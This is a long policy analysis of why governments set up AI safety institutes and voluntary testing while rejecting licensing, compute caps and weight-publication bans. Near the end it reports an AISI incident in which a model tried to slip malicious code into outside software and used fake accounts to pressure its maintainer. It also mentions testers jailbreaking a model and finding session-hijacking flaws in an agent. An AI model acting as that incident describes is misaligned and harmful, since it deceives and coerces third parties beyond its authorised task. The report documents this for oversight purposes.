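# Why governments adopted AI safety institutes and voluntary testing but not licensing or compute caps

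## What did the commissioned studies recommend, and what was adopted?

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI models that are at or near the highest capability at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. These models learn by predicting the next word across millions or billions of documents, and can then hold a conversation, translate, pass school exams and write code. Only a few companies could afford to build one. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published in October 2023, put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and forecast that it would reach hundreds of millions or even billions.

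The companies that built AI models held much of the knowledge about them. Between 2022 and 2024, several governments paid for, ordered or wrote studies of what the models could do and what might go wrong. A recurring worry was that people might misuse a model, for instance to carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. Another was that developers might lose control of a system that acts on its own. The studies' recommendations ranged from no remedies to prison sentences.

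### The measures in plain words

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It usually cannot force a company to hand over a model or block a model's release. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year. Both rely mainly on voluntary testing, in which companies let them evaluate models even though the law doesn't require it.

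Licensing is much stricter because it bars a company from developing or releasing a model until an authority permits it, much as a drug maker may not sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it.

Several proposals are based on the amount of computation, or compute, used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten (10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros). A compute cap is a legal upper limit on that total. A compute threshold is an amount above which duties begin, such as reporting the training run to the government, while the training itself stays legal. A company planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to report it under a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but would have to shrink it under a cap of 10²⁶.

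Compute appeals to regulators because a company can calculate it before the model exists, whereas nobody can reliably predict which particular abilities the finished model will have. But it is an imperfect measure. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that rate holds, performance that required 10²⁵ FLOP in one year would require about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, so a model with the same performance could fall below a 10²⁵ threshold.

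Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm or be punished for it. A court usually applies it after something has gone wrong, while a licensing authority decides beforehand whether to allow an activity.

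### The British papers of October 2023

The British government wrote its studies for the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier it published a report in three parts. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, lists the parts as the discussion paper on capabilities and risks, a security assessment of generative AI up to 2025 that drew partly on intelligence sources, and a paper on longer-term risks by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence.

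The discussion paper concludes only that more research into AI risk is necessary. Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. The UK government stated on the paper's web page that the paper did not represent government policy.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) states that it is not a policy paper, and it sets out no policy responses. Civil servants at the science office consulted more than 50 experts for it between April and September 2023. It sketches five scenarios for 2030 and judges that the evidence was too thin to rule out an existential threat from future models, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. It also notes that there were no agreed measures of dangerous capability and that such measures would help. Developing them is roughly the job a testing institute later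 took on. The report mentions approval processes in passing, as an example of how society might manage risky capabilities.

The closest British equivalent to a list of recommendations was *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published on 27 October 2023. It describes nine practices for frontier AI companies. Leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023: testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information with governments and others, securing model weights, accepting vulnerability reports from outsiders, marking AI-generated material, and researching risks. The government added three more: monitoring misuse, checking training data, and responsible capability scaling. Under responsible capability scaling, a company specifies in advance how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will add at each level, and when it will pause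 development if those safeguards are not ready.

The government denied that it was suggesting or mandating any particular combination of these practices, and said companies were best placed to judge which ones applied to them. That denial is slightly too strong, since the same document does "suggest" two of the additions. Still, civil servants had essentially published a list of options, made up of practices that some companies already followed and others that academics and campaigners had discussed.

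At the technology secretary's request, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their own safety policies alongside the recommendation, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Because the companies complied at nearly the same time as the recommendation was made, it is hard to call this a test of whether a government acts on expert advice.

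### An international report without recommendations

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a shared account of the science, reasoning that countries that disagreed about regulation might still agree about the facts. Bengio chaired the work, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024, after about six months. According to the catalogue entry for *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), 75 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The panel for the full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), also included a nominee from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A second edition followed in February 2026.

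The writers had full discretion over the report's content, but their task was to supply evidence. The UK government stated on the official page for the January 2025 edition that the report recommends no specific policies, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) said the same of the second edition. They wrote that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They left governments to choose between these risks.

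A survey of methods can still influence policy. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw picked out model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches that the report highlights. Companies were already doing all three voluntarily. The panel's membership also changed. The 2026 edition lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members.

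### The Gladstone plan

The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, put out a tender in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. It wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gives technical briefings to officials, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The company delivered its plan on 26 February 2024, and it became public on 11 March.

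Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on *Defense in Depth* and spoke to more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and frontier AI companies. Unlike the British civil servants, they had a mandate to propose action. The first page nevertheless carries a disclaimer that the views in the plan are its authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. *Defense in Depth* also concedes that some of its recommendations might be flawed and asks for specialists to vet them.

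The plan has five parts, or "lines of effort", ordered roughly from what a president could do within one to three years to what Congress and other countries would have to do over four years or more.

**Interim safeguards.** The executive branch would create an AI Observatory to keep the government up to date on the field, and a task force to oversee a first set of mandatory safeguards for developers. It would also tighten control over the supply chain of advanced chips. The full plan lists existing statutes that might supply the legal authority, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, but acknowledges that they might not apply. In that case, the fallback is to call on the companies to follow the safeguards voluntarily.

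**Preparedness.** Officials would set up working groups across agencies, train staff, agree on warning signs of a dangerous development, and write contingency plans for it.

**Research and standards.** The government would develop testing standards and pay for safety research, including work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The study acknowledged that the tests safety institutes depend on have limits. Evaluators can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot prove that it has none, and developers have ways to get a good result if they want one.

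The proposal for a licensing agency and a liability regime drew the most attention. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and grant licences. TIME reported that companies would need permission to train and deploy new models above one level of compute, and that training above a second, higher level would be illegal. The agency could raise the upper limit as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous.

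The full plan gives an example with four tiers, divided at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The third tier covers models whose theft or leak could irreversibly damage national security, and the fourth covers models too dangerous to develop for now because their developers might lose control of them. A model can also enter the third tier by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. This rule is meant to catch capable models trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

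The plan bases its proposals on what it calls the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. Its example aims for a timeline of 18 months for a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, under worst-case assumptions. Eighteen months is about 47 million seconds. An outside estimate puts the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so finishing in that time requires chips that together sustain about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. With ten times as many chips, training takes less than two months. If better algorithms halve the amount of computation, it takes nine months on the original chips. A regulator who wants to hold the timeline at 18 months therefore has to watch hardware, training runs and research into algorithms, and the plan has proposals on all three. It raises the possibility of blocking the publication of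 research that makes training more efficient, but acknowledges that this could hurt US industry and prove unworkable.

Readers took the tier boundaries as recommendations, and many found them absurdly low. Harris, the lead author, replied in an online discussion that the numbers only illustrated how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that the agency would have to choose its own. The correction is fair, and TIME had described the figures as an example from the start. But the example still shows how cautious the authors were prepared to be. TIME put the upper limit just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. By the outside estimate, however, GPT-4 had used more than 10²⁵, so a cap at that level would have outlawed training a model that was already on sale.

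The study recommended that the authorities urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail for offenders. Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his colleagues had spent a long time looking for a way to avoid this proposal. They made it because a user who holds the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and because publication can't be undone. Harris also told VentureBeat that open models do help safety research, but that their risks come to outweigh the benefits as they grow more powerful.

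Under the liability proposals, developers would owe a duty of care that includes preventing accidental harm, securing model weights and keeping out unauthorised users. Breaches would bring civil liability, and the most serious would be crimes. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licences or, at the extreme, halt development across the industry. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

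**International law.** The United States would build support abroad for the same safeguards and write them into treaties. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply of advanced chips. US export licences might require chips to have built-in technology that reveals whether they are being used for a large training run.

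Jeremie Harris, the company's chief executive, said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the question was not how to stop AI development, and spoke of common-sense safeguards that researchers themselves were often calling for. Greg Allen, who directed an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought the cap was extremely unlikely to become US policy. He told TIME that the government's approach was to set thresholds for extra transparency and regulation, and that only an outside shock would change it. On open weights, he objected that US law stops at the border and developers might move to Europe.

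Other commissioned studies recommended less drastic measures. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, advised the government to gather evidence on open-weight models first and to restrict them only if the evidence justified it. In 2025 a group of experts reported to California's governor on rules for frontier developers.

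### What governments put into effect

This section classes each recommended measure as adopted, weakened, rejected or reversed. A measure is adopted if at least one government has put it into effect with roughly the force the study gave it, so a voluntary measure qualifies if companies follow it. It is weakened if it is in effect without a power or duty that was central to the proposal. It is rejected if no government has put it into effect, whether because a legislature voted it down, an executive vetoed it or nobody in office proposed it. It is reversed if a government issued it and later withdrew it. A change of name does not count as a reversal if the work continues. Laws that have passed but not yet taken effect do not count either way.

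Under this rule, one country can adopt what another rejects or reverses, so the entries below name the places where each outcome applies. They describe the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who recommended it | Where governments adopted it | In what form | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Harris and colleagues proposed a similar body, the AI Observatory | UK and US (2023), then several others | Public testing body, usually without power to compel | Adopted; both continue under new names |
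| Voluntary testing | UK government, as one practice on a menu | UK and US | Agreements with companies | Adopted; continues |
| Published company safety policies | UK government | UK (2023); later the EU and California | Voluntary at first, then a legal duty in some places | Adopted, and stricter than the original |
| Safety research and standards | Harris and colleagues; the UK government called for research | UK and US | Largely through the institutes | Adopted; continues |
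| Preparedness and emergency powers | Harris and colleagues | UK and US, in part | Institutes monitor models; no agency has the plan's power to halt the industry | Weakened |
| Controls on chip exports | Harris and colleagues, who wanted them tighter | US, since October 2022 | Binding export rules | In force before the plan; several revisions since |
| Compute thresholds | Harris and colleagues, as steps in a licensing system | US (2023), EU, California, South Korea | Duties to report or manage risks, without a permit | Weakened; reversed at US federal level in January 2025, in force elsewhere |
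| Licensing | Harris and colleagues | China, for services open to the public | Security assessment and registration before launch | Rejected in the US and UK; China's rule predates the plan |
| Compute cap | Gladstone, as TIME reported | Nowhere | None | Rejected |
| Ban on publishing weights | Gladstone, as TIME reported | Nowhere | A US export rule of January 2025 covered only unpublished weights | Ban rejected; export rule reversed in May 2025 |
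| Civil and criminal liability regime | Harris and colleagues | Nowhere in the form proposed | Fines in some places for breaking disclosure duties | Rejected; the European Commission dropped its own AI liability proposal in 2025 |
| Treaty and international agency | Harris and colleagues | Nowhere | Joint declarations and a shared scientific report | Rejected; the scientific report continues |

In most of these rows, governments adopted the voluntary measures and not the binding ones, but there are exceptions. Chip export controls are binding and expensive for the companies they affect, and the United States had them before any of the studies appeared. Companies first published safety policies voluntarily, at the request of the British technology secretary, but some places now require them by law. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that twelve companies had published or updated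 such policies during 2025, that most risk management was still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of it into law.

American states were part of that shift. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint from that summer, which would write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. The blueprint would also make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. By mid-2026, even a frontier developer was arguing over which duties should bind it and at which level of government. A narrower version of the title's claim is firmer. No government has capped training compute, and outside China, no government in the table legally requires a permit before a company releases a frontier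 model.

Two entries depend on judgement. The AI Observatory was meant to monitor the field and keep officials informed, but the plan includes little about it doing laboratory testing, so a stricter reader might list no recommender in the first row. China's registration rule came as much from its control of online content as from fear of catastrophe. It belongs under licensing because a company needs official approval before launch, whatever the reasons for granting or refusing it.

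### Uptake is not influence

The table records uptake, meaning that a government put a recommended measure into effect. Influence means that it did so at least partly because of the study. The dates alone show that uptake can occur without influence.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, according to a government press release reproduced by UKPOL. That was the day after the discussion paper went online and the day before the list of company practices did. The UK government declared the institute launched at the summit a week later. The new institute could build on the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes as already at work inside the science and technology department. The discussion paper calls for more research, so its release the day before Sunak announced a research body looks like part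 of the same announcement.

The American case is clearer still, because Gladstone delivered its finished plan almost four months after the US institute was announced, so the plan cannot have led to it. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute at Bletchley on 1 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. In the US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), officials tied it to the executive order that Biden had signed earlier that week. A year later, the department credited the order again when it reported that the institute had its staff and a consortium of about 280 members.

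Jeremie and Edouard Harris may have changed officials' minds long before they began writing the plan, so the dates alone do not settle whether their advice had an effect. They had been briefing US officials since 2021 and, by their own account, reached everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. Outsiders cannot check whether those briefings changed anyone's mind, and consultants have an obvious interest in believing that they did.

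AISI helped produce the international report, so the influence ran partly from the institute to the study. AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the institute's own page for the interim edition, names AISI as the body that coordinated the work. Some of the same people were also involved at several stages. Bengio, for example, commented on the British discussion paper before the summit and then chaired the report that the summit commissioned. When such a study and such an institute both favour testing, their conclusions are not independent.

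*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's response to a public consultation, makes the one direct claim of influence. It credits the papers of October 2023 with laying the groundwork for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety. The government is praising its own work, but the claim is plausible because officials wrote the papers for the meeting that reached the agreement. The claim is also modest, since the agreement was to produce another study.

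Better evidence of influence would be a distinctive detail from a study that later appears in a law. The Gladstone plan has many such details, like the four tiers and the 18-month breakout timeline, but none of them appears in the US, European or Californian rules on frontier models. Those rules do use compute thresholds, but Biden's order set one at 10²⁶ FLOP four months before the plan came out, so the idea need not have come from Gladstone.

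The studies are also an uneven sample. Nearly every strict measure in the table comes from one plan by a small contractor, while the mild ones come largely from a government describing what it and the companies were already prepared to do. The international report makes no recommendations. The table alone therefore cannot show whether licensing failed because it was strict or because of who proposed it. Answering that requires looking at what happened when legislators and companies took up the same ideas.

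The State Department's bureau wanted the plan to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. In March 2024, TIME asked what the bureau had decided, but the department did not reply.

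## Why were safety institutes and voluntary tests easy to adopt, and what did they deliver?

Neither the British nor the American institute needed its own law. Each government set up a team inside an existing department and paid for it from ordinary spending. Such a team can start work within months, but it starts without legal powers, so it depends on AI companies for access to models and on politicians for funding and support.

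### How the two governments set up their institutes

The British institute began as a taskforce of experts on large AI models, for which the government set aside £100 million in April 2023. Sunak turned it into AISI that autumn. AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had no separate legal existence, so ministers could create it much as they would any other team of civil servants. By spring 2024 it employed about thirty technical staff. Tech Monitor reported that the Commons science committee, which reviewed the government's AI policy that spring, credited the people involved with moving quickly. AI policy has since changed departments, and the minister for AI now sits in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister from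 the science committee's chair.

The American institute took on the AI testing tasks that Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department. NIST, its parent agency, develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies are mostly free to ignore. The institute had no money of its own until March 2024, when Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the annual spending law. The Commerce Department named a director and a chief technology officer in February 2024 and five more senior staff in April.

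CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed again, now has a far smaller budget than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the centre needs $84 million a year to do the work set out in Trump's own AI action plan, more than five times either figure for its current budget.

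Other governments copied the design. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan, and say British officials often helped set them up. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, which several other national institutes use, including the American one. A new institute can therefore begin with a small staff and free tools. The network's members are not all alike, though, since the EU's representative, the AI Office, also enforces the EU's AI law.

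### Cheap for whom?

The usual explanation is that institutes impose little burden. That could mean they need little government spending, take up little of the legislature's time, or cause companies little loss. All three are true of institutes, so it is hard to tell from institutes alone which one mattered. A licensing office is a better test because it imposes a heavy burden in some of these ways but not in others.

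Public spending does not seem to explain why governments adopted safety institutes and rejected other measures. A licensing office would cost more to run than an institute, because it would need the same evaluators plus lawyers, inspectors and people to hear appeals. But Congress could fund it through fees on AI companies, just as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget of nearly $1 billion a year from the companies it regulates. Even without fees, the sums are small by government standards: $84 million is roughly one dollar in every 80,000 that the federal government spends. Some of the other rejected measures would have cost the public very little. Existing courts would hear most liability cases, and a ban on publishing model weights would need some investigators and prosecutors.

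The time it takes to pass legislation is a more plausible explanation. A government can hire testers without asking parliament, but it usually needs a statute to forbid a company from selling a lawful product. The statute has to define which models it covers, create a regulator, set penalties and provide for appeals. Congress has been slow even with a much easier task. CAISI was more than two and a half years old when, in June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

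Still, legislators find time for laws they want. California and New York both passed laws that make large frontier developers publish their safety policies. The British government had promised an AI bill but not passed one. In October 2026 it instead proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Adding a clause to an existing bill takes far less parliamentary time than passing a separate one, so for at least part of the previous three years the government probably lacked the will to legislate rather than the time.

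Avoiding the legislature also has a drawback, because a later government can undo the arrangement without a vote. An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News describes recent changes at CAISI, none of which required amending a statute. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will now soften its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

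### What a wait costs a developer

A safety institute is a small burden for the companies. They give it some staff time and access to a model, but keep the control over the release date that they would lose under licensing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would earn its developer $6 billion a year more than the model it replaces, and that half of this would remain after the cost of running it. Releasing it 30 days late would cost the developer 30/365 of $3 billion, or about $247 million. That is about sixteen times CAISI's reported budget of $15 million, and nearly three times the $84 million CAISI is said to need.

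This assumes that the developer never recovers the lost month's revenue, for instance because a successor will replace the model on a fixed date. If the whole schedule slides by a month and customers wait, the developer earns the same money a month later. At a 10% annual cost of capital, receiving a year's $3 billion 30 days late costs about $25 million, a tenth of the cost of losing the month's revenue.

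Which figure is closer to the truth depends largely on whether rivals also wait. A developer that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. If a law makes every developer wait, only foreign companies outside its reach can gain an advantage. A uniform 30-day rule could therefore cost a company less than a voluntary 30-day pause. But the illustration leaves out the risks of licensing that companies have most reason to fear. The authority could refuse a licence or take much longer than 30 days to decide.

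The burden on companies separates the adopted measures from the rejected ones better than public spending does. Institutes, voluntary tests and published safety policies leave a developer free to decide whether and when to release a model, whereas licences, compute caps and bans on publishing weights take that decision away. The disclosure laws support this because they passed despite using up legislative time, and they leave the decision with the developer. Chip export controls fit less well, since governments adopted them even though they are expensive for companies, but most of the direct loss falls on chipmakers and not on AI developers. China also adopted a registration rule that does take the decision away. So the pattern holds for Western governments and for one burden, the loss of control over release, and it does not show that companies' objections caused the outcome.

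British ministers have given another reason, which has little to do with cost. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a government witness said the plan was to build capability in the public sector first, particularly through AISI, and then regulate quickly where things go wrong. This has some merit, because a licensing authority without reliable tests would have no good grounds for refusing anyone. But the argument gets weaker as an institute gets better, and by the autumn of 2026 AISI had been testing models for about three years.

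### What the companies promised

The institutes work within a series of commitments that companies made to governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest set. Seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Six of the eight commitments also appear on the British list of October 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities, securing model weights and marking AI-generated material. The other two are to publish what the companies' models can and cannot do, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

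The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

| When | Agreement | What companies promised | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | White House commitments | The eight promises above | Nobody |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | To work with governments on testing models before and after release | The institutes, if companies give them access |
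| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | To publish safety policies with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below them | Mostly the companies |
| August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with the US institute | Access to major new models before and after release | The institute |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits | The auditor and the company's board |

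The Seoul commitments are the strictest on paper because they include a promise to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Chinese companies have made similar promises at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before making them public. China already required these companies to undergo a security assessment, so voluntary promises can exist alongside binding rules.

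Trump signed the latest American agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. However, the agreement says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the agreement, but ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

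By the summer of 2026, the American testing agreements were becoming less clearly voluntary. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both got the government's go-ahead before releasing their latest models widely, under a process the administration called voluntary.

### Inside a voluntary test

The company normally gives the institute's testers remote access to the model and keeps the weights on its own computers. For some tests it also supplies a version with the safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about whether a model could help make a weapon if it refuses to discuss the subject. Testers often get access only shortly before launch, when the model is nearly finished and the company has already planned its release.

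Safety institutes give models tasks in areas where a failure could do serious harm. In the autumn of 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. The American testers succeeded in most cases, using tricks that anyone could find online.

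The company sees the results first, so it can fix problems before an attacker learns of them. Officials can use the findings to brief ministers and other agencies. Publication is also optional, so the public sees a summary only if the institute releases one. The institutes did so for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, but CAISI has since stopped publishing its reports.

After a test, the company decides what to do about the findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works best in cases like this, where the company wants to know about a fault and can fix it quickly. If the only remedy were a delay of several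 months, the testers could argue with the company and warn their ministers, but they could not order the company to wait.

Testing can also create risks. In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to slip malicious code into someone else's software and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. AISI tightened the security of its test environment and examined why the model had behaved this way, while Anthropic did its own analysis. The episode is embarrassing for a safety institute, but it also revealed how the model can behave, and AISI published a report on it without any law requiring it to.

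### How well the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies keep their promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and checked each one against the public record of all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if the researchers found documents it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had met that part of the commitment. Two researchers judged each of the 480 items separately. They agreed on 363, and the whole team discussed the rest.

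The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments. If so, some of the apparent compliance comes from companies promising what they already planned to do.

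The scores on individual items follow the same pattern. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, based on their agreements with the US institute. Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights. The paper gives the average for this as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two points out of three, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

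The scores do not show that the companies broke about half of their promises. Some are too low because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well but sensibly keep quiet about how. Others are too high. Half of the companies had no models that produce sound or images, yet most of these got full marks for labelling such material. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also had no comparable scores from before July 2023, so they could not measure how far the commitments changed companies' behaviour. They did establish that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises. They blame the design of the commitments, because the White House asked for public promises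 but set up no way to check them.

The 2026 accord only partly addresses this. It adds an outside auditor, but the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies tell the public what they have done to meet each commitment.

The promise to stop has held up less well than the promises to publish. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did, arguing that a lone pause would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. The argument has some merit, since a lone pause has the same problem as the 30-day wait, with more at stake: one company stops and its rivals do not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September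 2026 to "pace the frontier", which is consistent with the view that a slowdown has to bind everyone. But Anthropic had set its own promise, so it could change it when keeping it looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

### Who decides whether AISI gets a model?

Doubts about access arose within months of the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 the Commons science committee expressed concern about suggestions that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was supposed to be a major part of its work, Wired-Gov reported. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

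Relations then seem to have improved. In a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a government speaker praised AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full test to a conversation, but this account was still much more favorable than the one from 2024.

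Four months later the arrangement broke down. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

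The Trump administration soon withdrew the request. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, seventeen days after the first report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which saw the reversal as a softer American line on international safety work. So AISI lost its access because of a foreign government's request and regained it when that government reversed course. The British government may have lobbied hard in between, but the companies had no legal duty to give AISI access.

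Such a duty might not have settled the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a conflict between British law and the wishes of the US government, and they have more to fear from the US government. But the White House had only made a request, and a company that wants to cooperate with both governments can more easily decline a request if it can say that the law obliges it to.

### What AISI found, and what MPs think it lacks

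The case for voluntary access rests on its results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department. A vulnerability that a company repairs before launch is a real gain, even if the company could have refused the test. A hostile relationship might have led to fewer repairs, because testers rely on the company's engineers to explain how its safeguards work. The count is limited evidence, since it comes from the government and does not show how serious the flaws were or how many the testers missed.

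AISI has also given ministers their own experts to consult. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute believed that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and credited Sunak with founding the institute. Without staff who worked with these models, a government would have had to rely on the companies or their critics for such a warning.

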